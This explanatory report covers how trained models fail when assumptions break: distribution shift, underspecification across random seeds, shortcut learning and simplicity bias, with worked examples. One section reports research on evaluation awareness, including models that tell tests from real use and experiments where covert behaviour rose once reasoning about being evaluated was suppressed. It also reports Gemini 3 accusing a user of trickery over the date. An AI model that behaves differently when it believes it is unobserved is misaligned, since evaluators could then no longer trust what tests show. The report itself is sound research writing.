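# How Models Behave When Their Assumptions About the World Fail

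## What a trained model takes for granted about its surroundings

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. Developers choose the model's general form, today usually a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Instead of writing the rule that connects inputs to outputs themselves, they use a training procedure that changes the weights little by little until the outputs come close to the right answers on a large collection of examples. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, is trained in two stages. In pre-training it learns to predict the next word or word fragment (a token) in a huge body of text, and in post-training it learns from examples of the answers its developers want.

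Training reduces the average error on the training examples, which statisticians call the empirical risk. Users care about the risk, which is the average error over every case the model will meet in use. Nobody has all those cases, so developers estimate the risk by holding back part of the data, training on the rest, and measuring the error on the held-out part. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not a difference between the data set and the world, because the held-out examples come from the same collection as the others. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) notes that supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers) traditionally assumes that training data and deployment data share one distribution. This means that each kind of input, with its answer, is equally common in both.

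A benchmark is a standard test that many developers run to compare their models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some broader phenomenon. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks the paper reviews, fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks. The paper also discusses exams that students sit without a calculator, such as the American competition AIME. The people who write such exams choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a score measures how well a model does with numbers of that kind and would not predict its performance on larger ones.

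The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* has a harsher case in its section *Environment and Distribution Shift*. A company building self-driving cars trained a roadside detector partly on images from a video-game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine and was a disaster in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned the texture. (Such a cue, which predicts the right answer in training but is not what makes the answer right, is a shortcut.)

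### Inputs, environment and the model's own situation

The detector relied on an assumption. In this report, an assumption is a condition that a model's computation relies on, and that either held throughout training or that someone told the model is true. The model need not represent the condition internally. The detector's computation gave right answers as long as all roadsides shared the same texture, even if nothing inside the detector represented that fact.

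Many of a trained model's assumptions are about its inputs, including which sensor produces them, what format they are in and what range of values they cover. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a simple example, a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night, when contrast and brightness are different.

A model can also depend on assumptions about how its environment behaves, including roads, software tools and other agents, human or artificial. Using the model can break these assumptions. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. If the lender starts granting loans on that basis, applicants notice, and soon they all wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy. Shoes predicted repayment in the old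 data, but they stop doing so once the lender bases decisions on them.

The remaining assumptions are about the model's own situation, such as today's date, whether the current conversation is a test, and which files or accounts it may touch. *Taken out of context* (2023) uses the term "situational awareness" for a model's ability to recognise that it is a model and whether it is in training, testing or deployment. Google's Gemini 3 got the date wrong in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day before its release, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Its pre-training data ended in 2024, and at first it had no internet connection. Its replies denied that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery, as dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* recounts. Once it had live information, it gave the right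 date and apologised.

A search tool did not solve the problem. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Gemini's hypothetical present*, a forum post from early 2026, quotes Gemini 3 Pro's chain of thought on ordinary news questions. The model received real search results from 2026 but described them as "alternate reality or satire", or as simulated material for a test. In one case the prompt gave the correct date, and the model took that as further evidence of a test. The final answers were nearly always reasonable, so checking only the answers would have missed most of this.

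### Distribution shift in symbols

The standard vocabulary for broken assumptions is statistical. Write x for the input and y for the right answer. The training data have some joint distribution P(x, y), which one can split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

A distribution shift is a difference between the data or situations in training and those in deployment. An input or situation is in-distribution if it is like those in training, and out-of-distribution if it differs from them in a way that affects the model's computation. P(x) is the probability of each input, and P(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the input. Similarly, P(y) is the probability of each answer, and P(x|y) is the probability of each input given the answer. Three kinds of distribution shift have their own names.

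In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the distribution of labels given an input, P(y|x), stays fixed. The textbook's example is a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then receives cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the correct label for any given picture stays the same even though the classifier now sees a different kind of picture.

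In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays fixed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia predictor whose training set contains 0.1% pneumonia patients, and which then runs through a winter outbreak. The disease looks the same on an X-ray as before; there is just more of it. This has a consequence that is easy to miss, which is that P(y|x) moves as well. Take cough as the only input, and suppose (the figures are invented) that 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. With pneumonia at 0.1%, Bayes' rule gives

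P(pneumonia|cough) = 0.8 × 0.001 / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.999) ≈ 0.8%

When 5% of patients have pneumonia, the same formula gives a patient with a cough about a 30% chance of having it. A model that still uses the August rate in January will underestimate that chance, even though people with and without pneumonia are as likely to cough as before.

In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input now requires a different answer. In the textbook case, P(x) stays fixed. Names for soft drinks vary across the United States, for example, so a translation system can use the right word for one region but the wrong word for another. A change in the environment's behaviour is often a concept shift too. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a traffic-light controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. When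 traffic patterns change, the same queue can develop over the next few minutes differently from how it did in training, and the controller can't detect this from the vehicle counts.

Chen and Xia show that concept shift, as earlier theory defines it, has no definite value where deployment inputs fall outside the range that training covered. Measuring it requires comparing the old P(y|x) with the new one at the same x, but the training distribution does not fix any P(y|x) for an input that never occurred in training. Chen and Xia repair the definition by pairing each deployment input with nearby training inputs and comparing the answers across each pair. This makes the shift measurable, but the model still produces an output for the unfamiliar input that the training data did not determine.

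### Why a wrong date is not just another shift

P(x), P(y) and P(y|x) describe the world that supplies the questions and answers, and they have no term for what a model assumes about its own situation. The right answer to "What year is it?" changes every January, so a model with an old answer is facing a concept shift, but two models facing exactly the same shift may treat different years as the present. An assumption of this kind can also be false without any unusual data. For example, a prompt may falsely state that the model is in a test environment and still look just like thousands of prompts from training.

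*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes distribution shift, which captures differences in inputs, from cases where a model responds differently to the same task because it classifies the context differently. The paper measures this second effect as the gap between a model's score on some behaviour in test-like contexts and its score in contexts that resemble ordinary use. A short proof shows that no averaged score can reveal the gap. Suppose one model behaves well in every test-like context and in no ordinary one, while another behaves well half the time in both. Over an equal mix of contexts, both models score one half, but the gap is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

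*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The benchmark does not measure how often models draw this distinction unprompted or act on it. In at least some models, though, the assumption "this is a test" does affect behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research in which covert behaviour went up when the experimenters suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and went down when they inserted reasoning about being in an evaluation.

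### What is inside a model, and how researchers look

If the data do not settle what a model does once an assumption fails, the rest of the explanation has to come from its internal structure, meaning how it arrives at its output. People use this term for several levels of description. The weights describe the model completely but are almost useless to a reader. When the network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers often find that a direction in the space of activations tracks something recognisable, such as a year, and they call such a direction a feature. The learned rule is the procedure that leads from features to output, for example "find the year in the sentence, then choose the tense of the verb".

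A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from a model's activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a probe to distinguish tests from real use. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and subtracted the activations for the evaluator prompts from those for the user prompts. The average difference defined a direction, and the probe scored each new prompt by its position along that direction. In all six models they examined, the score separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The models hardly ever mentioned the distinction in their output; an automated judge found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. However, benchmark questions and real chats also differ in style, and a probe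 may pick up style. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) also warns that a probe can accurately read information that the model never uses.

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In an ablation, they disable or neutralise part of the network and see how the output changes. They can also edit activations by replacing or adding numbers while the network runs. *MURANO* (2026) describes one way to do this, called activation patching, in which researchers record an activation while the model processes one input, insert it at the same place during a run on another input, and measure how the output changes. Another way is steering, which pushes the activations along a chosen direction. Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models along their probe direction. Pushing towards the "test" side made the models' output mention evaluation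 more often, raising the judge's score by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Pushing the other way had little effect, perhaps because the starting rate was already close to zero.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used two methods to measure which year a model takes to be the current one. They asked the model directly, and they also had it continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" for many different years, noting the first year at which the combined probability of "is", "are" and "will" exceeded that of "was" and "were". After post-training, the two measures agreed to within about a year, so from the outside the model would appear to hold a single assumption about the date.

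The researchers intervened on OLMo2-7B and found a single direction that affects verb tense, in the activations at the year's last token across layers 4 to 22. Swapping in the value from a sentence about another year changed the tense to suit that year. Ablations gave the same token and layers. But the researchers found no consistent pathway when they used ablations to study the year the model states when asked. The parts of the model that affected the answer varied with the wording of the question. The most influential position was often the first token of the prompt, even when that token had nothing to do with time.

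A model that has been told the date can give the right year when asked but still use verb tenses that fit the old one. In a smaller model of the same family, trained with system prompts (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) that gave a date, a prompt naming a new year changed the stated year correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but changed the year implied by verb tense for only 1.7%. Directly editing the weights that govern tense brought the implied year to within six years of the target in all eight cases, but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

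The undated essay *When your machine collapses* argues, in engineering terms, that every model makes assumptions about the outside world, that real use will break some of them, and that how the model then behaves depends heavily on its internal structure. If that is right, a benchmark score omits information its readers need, because many different structures can earn the same score (a problem known as underspecification). After an assumption fails, the model keeps producing outputs, which may be harmless, useless or dangerous.

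## Why models with equal test scores can fail differently

The essay *When your machine collapses* replies to an April 2022 tweet by the machine-learning researcher Preetum Nakkiran. Nakkiran wrote that for most applications he was not sure why people cared so much whether a model was only memorising and recombining its training data. He asked why anyone should care where it came from if it does what its user wants. The tweet promised "lots of disclaimers", and according to the essay he gave several later in the thread, so he was not claiming that a model's insides never matter.

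The author objects that once deployment breaks an assumption, the model may no longer do what its user wants, and its internals then matter. The author also makes the bolder claim that two models which reach the same goal and fail in the same ways are almost certainly the same model internally, but in a footnote calls this a gut feeling and hopes someone has a rigorous proof.

### Two machines that triple a number

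The essay illustrates this with two machines that multiply one input by a fixed number. Both also take a second input, which doesn't affect the result as long as everything works. The example below has the same form, but its formulas and numbers are not from the essay. Machine A computes 3x + (z − z) and machine B computes 3x · (z/z). With x = 10 and z = 5, both return 30. They agree on every other test too, unless z is zero, in which case B has no answer.

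Each machine reads z twice. Suppose that one of the two readings sticks at 1.

| | Both readings work | First reading stuck at 1 | Second reading stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 30 | 30 + (1 − 5) = 26 | 30 + (5 − 1) = 34 |
| Machine B | 30 | 30 · (1/5) = 6 | 30 · (5/1) = 150 |

The fault puts A's answer off by 4 for every x and B's off by a factor of five, so which machine is worse depends on the input. At x = 1000, A returns 2996 or 3004, which is good enough for many purposes, while B returns 600 or 15,000. At x = 0, B returns the correct answer, 0, while A returns −4 or 4. If both readings stick at 1, both machines return the correct answer. Nobody could learn this by testing the working machines, but anyone who can read the two formulas can work it out quickly.

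### Redundant inputs in a trained model

Training data often contain inputs that duplicate each other. For example, two thermometers side by side might give readings x1 and x2 that are equal in every training and held-out example. Suppose a model predicts the temperature they both show as w1·x1 + w2·x2, and training has to find the weights w1 and w2. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit both the training data and the held-out data perfectly.

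Then the second thermometer fails and reads 0 while the first reads 10.

| Weights (w1, w2) | Error on held-out data | Output on (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 10 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 5 |
| (3, −2) | 0 | 30 |

Since the weights add up to 1, the prediction equals x2 + w1·(x1 − x2), so these models can disagree only when the two readings differ. If both thermometers drift upwards by 3 degrees, all four models are wrong by exactly 3 degrees. Models that differ inside can fail identically when one assumption breaks and very differently when another does, so the essay's bolder claim could be true only if "the same ways" covers every possible fault.

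Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. For squared error, each step changes w1 in proportion to the current error times x1, and w2 in proportion to the same error times x2. The readings x1 and x2 are equal in training, so both weights always change by the same amount. If both start at zero, they stay equal and settle at (1/2, 1/2), where their sum is 1. For example, with readings and target all equal to 1 and a step size of 1/4, both weights go through 0, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375 on their way to 0.5.

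That answer depends on the starting weights, because training keeps the difference w1 − w2 fixed. A run that starts at (0.2, 0) ends at (0.6, 0.4) and outputs 6 on the broken input instead of 5. Neural networks usually start from small random weights, which depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Two runs with different seeds can therefore reach the same score but behave differently when a thermometer fails.

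### Underspecification

Later papers cite *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) for its statement of this problem. In that paper, a training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. D'Amour and Heller describe the problem in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021) as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those their pipeline enforces.

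The 2020 paper distinguishes underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which every well-trained copy of a model has the same defect. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and a model trained on such photographs gets its best test score by using the ink. With underspecification, a model without the defect could score just as well, but nothing in training favours it, so different copies have different defects.

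One of the paper's simple examples is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a patient stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 (illustrative figures, not the paper's) both give growth of 0.2 a day. But with the first pair, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, compared with less than 5% with the second.

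Polygenic risk scores, which predict a trait from many genetic variants, are another example similar to the two thermometers. Because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, several variants can serve almost equally well as predictors. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for the pressure inside the eye, choosing different variants from each cluster of similar ones. The scores performed about equally well on British test subjects, but their performance varied far more on "non-British" subjects from the same database. A score's rank in one group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (0.135).

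A neural network has too many weights to list all the equally good solutions, so the researchers sampled them by training the same network on the same data several times, changing only the random seed or occasionally another small detail. They checked that the copies scored nearly the same on ordinary held-out data, then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to break a particular assumption. They examined how widely the copies' stress-test results varied, whether ordinary scores predicted that variation, and whether it was larger than chance would explain.

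The first case study used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained on the photo collection ImageNet. Their accuracy on ordinary photos averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photos, accuracy averaged 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The spread depended on the type of corruption, and for changes in brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photos did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. Larger networks first trained on 300 million images showed the same pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points on ordinary photos and 1.9 points on photos with altered contrast.

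Two copies of ResNet-50 with equal accuracy disagreed on 16% of ordinary photos. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed on 51%. Disagreement rose partly because the copies got only 26% of ObjectNet right, and two models that both misclassify an image can choose different wrong labels.

Another case study concerned BERT, an early language model. The researchers pre-trained it five times with different seeds, then trained 20 models from each version to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences whose wording determines the answer, but where a model could also guess from the gender balance of a profession, for instance by linking "she" to a nurse. The researchers measured how closely each model's bias followed the real share of women in each profession. The correlation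 ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, about as wide a range as earlier work had found between different types of model. The strength of this correlation had almost no relation to accuracy (0.08), so a model could do well on the task without relying heavily on the shortcut.

A hospital model in the same paper suggests that a shortcut can sometimes be removed without lowering the test score. The model predicted acute kidney injury from patient records, and its copies relied to different degrees on the time of day and on which blood tests staff had ordered. When the researchers altered both in the test records, two copies that differed only in their random seed each changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without time information did as well as the original on the ordinary test.

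### Later evidence on random seeds

One reason for doubt is that seeds might only add noise to test scores, which seems largely true for ordinary accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, cite a 2023 study by Jordan in which seeds that did better on one test set did no better, on average, on a second (a correlation of 3.1%). D'Amour and colleagues likewise found that their copies differed on ImageNet by about as much as chance would produce. The differences on ObjectNet were larger than that, but still small in absolute terms.

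Le and Cao trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. They then gave each network to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that changing an image by less than a given amount cannot alter the network's answer. For one such amount, the verifier succeeded on an average of 54.3 images out of 100, with a standard deviation of 28.9. The verifier had five minutes per image, so some of this spread may reflect how hard a network is to analyse rather than how it behaves.

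*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives more direct evidence from speech recognition. The researchers adapted a speech model to 460 hours of audiobook recordings six times, changing only the random seed. On held-out audiobooks, the share of words the six versions got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, it differed by as much as 8.57 points, and the version that made the fewest errors on audiobooks made the most.

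All six runs started from the same released weights, so random starting weights, which were the cause in the thermometer example, cannot be the cause here. The main remaining candidates are the order of the training examples and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With dropout disabled, the seed still had most of its effect on the gaps in error rate between groups of speakers. This points to data order, although the researchers did not control every source of hardware randomness.

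More data did not consistently reduce the seed's influence on those gaps. The influence grew when the training data increased from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech, and it shrank but did not disappear with 960 hours of more varied speech. Training for three passes over the data instead of one made it larger. Ginjala and colleagues studied only one family of models, and estimates from six runs are rough. Still, their results suggest that underspecification is not just a symptom of too little training.

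Variation between seeds makes it harder to show that one model is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to a statistical test comparing medical-imaging models, and finds that a claim of superiority then needs a larger margin. Test scores are still useful because they often track performance under shift across models of widely differing quality. The seed experiments instead compare models with nearly equal scores and measure what still varies.

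### What behaviour reveals about a single agent

Retraining shows that copies of a model differ, but a user usually has only one copy, which they can watch for as long as they like. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much watching an agent (a system that chooses actions) helps predict what it will do when its environment changes.

The agent is assumed to act as if it consulted a world model, an internal representation of how its environment works. The world model is a structural causal model, which has a rule for computing each variable from other variables and hidden random factors. An intervention, written do(Z = 1), replaces the rule for Z with the constant 1 and leaves the other rules unchanged. The agent picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model.

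An agent is grounded in an environment if its world model is right about the effects of every decision there. In symbols, P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d, where V is all the variables, P̂_d is the world model's probabilities after decision d, and P_d is the real ones. Assuming that an agent is grounded in its training environment is generous, since it rules out any mistake about what the agent's actions do there.

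In the paper's example, a medical system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient does well and 0 if not, and blood pressure Z is also 0 or 1. There are five equally common hidden types of patient. For each type, the table gives the outcome under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1. It first shows the outcomes in the training environment, then the outcomes two possible world models predict if a second drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1.

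| Patient type | Usual Z | Y in training | World model 1, Z fixed at 1 | World model 2, Z fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both world models reproduce the training column exactly, so an agent with either one is grounded and prefers treatment 1. When blood pressure is fixed at 1, world model 1 scores treatment 0 at 0.2 and treatment 1 at 0.8, so an agent using it keeps choosing treatment 1. World model 2 scores them at 0.8 and 0.4, so an agent using it switches to treatment 0. The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, who never had a blood pressure of 1 in training. An observer therefore can't tell which world model an agent has by watching it in the training environment.

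The paper's Theorem 1 says when an observer can nevertheless rule out a decision. Let c be what the agent sees before it decides, and z the value that the intervention imposes. For each decision d, three numbers from the training data matter: the share s of cases that had both c and z, the average utility m in those cases, and the share u of cases that did not have z. In symbols, s = P_d(c, z), m = E_d[Y | c, z] and u = 1 − P_d(z). These numbers set the lowest and the highest expected utility that a grounded agent's world model could assign to the decision after the intervention:

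lowest(d) = m·s / (s + u)

highest(d) = (m·s + u) / (s + u)

The observer can rule out a decision b if and only if some other decision a has lowest(a) > highest(b). This means a must beat b even if every case the training data leave open goes badly for a and well for b.

The medical system receives no information about the patient before deciding, so the denominators equal 1, which simplifies the formulas. Under treatment 1, 40% of patients had Z = 1 and did well. The other 60% had Z = 0, so nobody knows how they would respond with Z = 1. The expected utility of treatment 1 can therefore be anything from 0.4 to 1.0. For treatment 0, the range is 0.2 to 0.8. Because the ranges overlap, the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

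More successful treatment would not have changed this. Suppose a fraction p of training cases already had the imposed value z, whichever decision the agent took. The condition then requires the success rates of a and b among those cases to differ by more than (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.4 the difference would have to exceed 1.5, which is impossible because rates lie between 0 and 1. At p = 0.9 it only has to exceed about 0.11. So behaviour can rule out some actions only when the intervention makes universal a situation that was already common in training.

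The theorem also requires the observer to know the probabilities of all the variables, including the agent's utility, after every possible decision. In practice, this means the agent must have tried every decision. The agent must evaluate its options using a world model that includes the intervention, so it has to know about the second drug. The theorem does not apply to an agent that wrongly believes nothing has changed.

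Bellot and colleagues relax some of these conditions, and the bounds get wider. In the medical example, the guaranteed advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is the lowest value for treatment 1 minus the highest for treatment 0, which is −0.4. A positive number would rule out treatment 0. If the agent's probabilities may differ from the real ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, a standard measure of the gap between distributions, the figure falls to −0.55. It falls to −0.64 if the agent pursues its own proxy for health, which agrees with the measured outcome at least 90% of the time when that outcome is good. If the agent learns that some variable's behaviour has changed but not how, the bound is −1, the worst possible value, for any pair of decisions, and the agent's past behaviour can't be used to rule out any decision.

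Observing an agent that is grounded in several environments and having reliable knowledge of the causal structure both narrow the range. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) restates, goes much further. Under certain regularity conditions, if an agent performs close to the optimum under each of a large set of local interventions, its behaviour determines an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. The model's error shrinks to zero as performance approaches the optimum.

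That requires success across far more situations than a benchmark normally covers. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that observing an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is not generally enough to recover every detail of the world model behind it. The hardest details to recover often concern rare transitions and bottleneck states.

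## Which rule a network learns when several fit the training data

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also bigger. At least three rules therefore give the right label: classify by shape, by number of white pixels, or by location. Held-out pictures made the same way also fit all three rules, and the network did very well on them. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned the location rule.

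Most people would say that shape was the intended rule, but nothing in the training pictures favours it over the other two. This is underspecification again, so something other than the data has to determine which rule the network learns. Here the network's design mattered, because having separate weights for every pixel let it use location directly. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have used the location shortcut. They also warn that collecting more data often doesn't resolve such ambiguities. Cows usually stand on grass, so even with a much larger collection of cow photographs, a network can still rely on detecting grass.

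### Simple cues and the amount of data

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. A variant of the two-thermometer example shows one way this can happen. Suppose the second thermometer uses units ten times as large, so it reads 1 when the first reads 10. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the second weight grows a tenth as fast as the first. If both weights start at zero, they end at about 0.99 and 0.099, and the model outputs 0.99 × 10 + 0.099 × 1 ≈ 10. If the second thermometer then fails and reads 0, the model still outputs 9.9, but if the first fails instead, the model outputs about 0.1.

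*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) uses two terms from earlier work to describe cues. A cue's predictivity is how often it gives the right label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract and use it. The two thermometers were equally predictive of the temperature, but one was more available.

A network can rely entirely on the most available feature and ignore another that also predicts the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, pairing 0 with a car and 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on them. Swapping the photographs between images had no effect on the networks' outputs, while swapping the digits made the outputs useless. Yet a network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% right. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse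 Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, on the same task, networks can learn to use the photographs through a method based on their top-ranked features.

In another of the 2020 experiments, the bias also lowered the ordinary test score. The data contained one simple cue that was right 95% of the time and several complex cues that were always right. The networks relied only on the simple cue and got about 5% of test examples wrong. Without that cue, the same networks learned the complex ones and made no errors.

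The amount of training data also affects the choice. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed wherever the rule predicts badly. With N training examples, its expected length, leaving out a term that is the same for every rule, is

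cost = L + N · D

where L is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule and D is the average number of extra bits per example. L counts once, however large the data set, while the cost of corrections grows with every example. The table uses invented figures for a task in which a network has to judge whether a handwritten digit is small or large. The digit's colour is a rough guide to the answer, and a watermark in the image gives further hints.

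| Rule | L | D | Cheapest when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,000 | 0.5 | below 10,000 |
| Digit shape | 5,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 to 500,000 |
| Digit shape and watermark | 50,000 | 0.01 | above 500,000 |

Only the shape rule would keep working if someone changed the colours and watermarks. So more data helps at first, because it leads the network to stop using the colour shortcut, but later does harm, because it leads the network to learn the watermarks.

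Marty and colleagues tested the two switches in separate experiments, using digit images with such colours and watermarks. They estimated L from how quickly a network learns each cue on its own, calculated where the theory predicts a switch, and then trained networks on data sets of many sizes. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks moved gradually from one cue to the other, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt change. The theory also assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of cues, which is rarely true outside a constructed task.

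What counts as simple depends partly on the type of network. Paren compared transformers, the networks behind today's language models, with plain layered networks. The label depended on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contained an odd number of 1s, a rule that is harder to learn when the string of bits is longer. The transformers did better when some labels were wrong, but they did poorly on long strings even when every label followed the rule. The plain networks showed the opposite pattern and improved steadily with more data. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used different training settings, so the type of network may not account for the whole difference.

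### A hundred copies of BERT

If two rules are about equally easy to learn, chance can determine which one a network learns. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes training the same pre-trained copy of the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On held-out examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

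A model can do well on this task by answering yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. To test for that shortcut, the researchers used pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the right answer is no. The models' accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with an average of 19%. Chance made less difference on pairs with a passive verb, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", where no model got more than 4% right.

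McCoy and colleagues think that training has many stopping points with equally low error, and that small accidents determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models that fits this account. In that work, the weights of the models that relied on shared words and those of the models that used grammar lie in separate regions of low error, with higher error between them.

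### Counting brackets or nesting them

BERT's training sentences are too varied for anyone to list every rule that fits them. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a task for which two such rules are known exactly. The researchers trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 round brackets as true or false. Here, o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols, and n is the length of the string.

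- The counting rule labels a string true if o(n) = c(n), so the two kinds of bracket are equally common.
- The nesting rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so no bracket closes before it has opened.

The string `())(()` has three opening and three closing brackets, so the counting rule labels it true. The running difference o(j) − c(j) is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. It drops below zero at the third symbol, a closing bracket with no matching opening bracket, so the nesting rule labels the string false.

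Half of the training examples satisfied both the nesting rule and the counting rule, and half satisfied neither, so a network could get every label right with either rule. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 out-of-distribution strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were not properly nested. They counted "false" as the correct answer, so a network that follows the nesting rule scores 100% and one that follows the counting rule scores 0%.

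The networks formed three clusters when the researchers mapped them by how similar their answers were. Networks in one cluster followed the counting rule, and 66 of the 270 accepted every string. Networks in another leaned towards the nesting rule, but most didn't follow it perfectly. In all, 28 networks rejected at least 90% of the strings, but only three rejected them all. The third cluster contained 18 networks that scored about 55% and gave nearly identical answers. They labelled a string true if it began with an opening bracket and false if it began with a closing one.

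| String | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | true |
| `(()(` | false | false | true |
| `())(()` | true | false | true |
| `))((` | true | false | false |

The second string is of a kind that occurs in training, and the first-symbol rule gives the wrong answer for it. Networks that used this rule on all strings could not have reached 99%, so the 18 in this cluster must have used something more accurate on familiar strings and the first-symbol rule only on unfamiliar ones.

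### Leftover circuits

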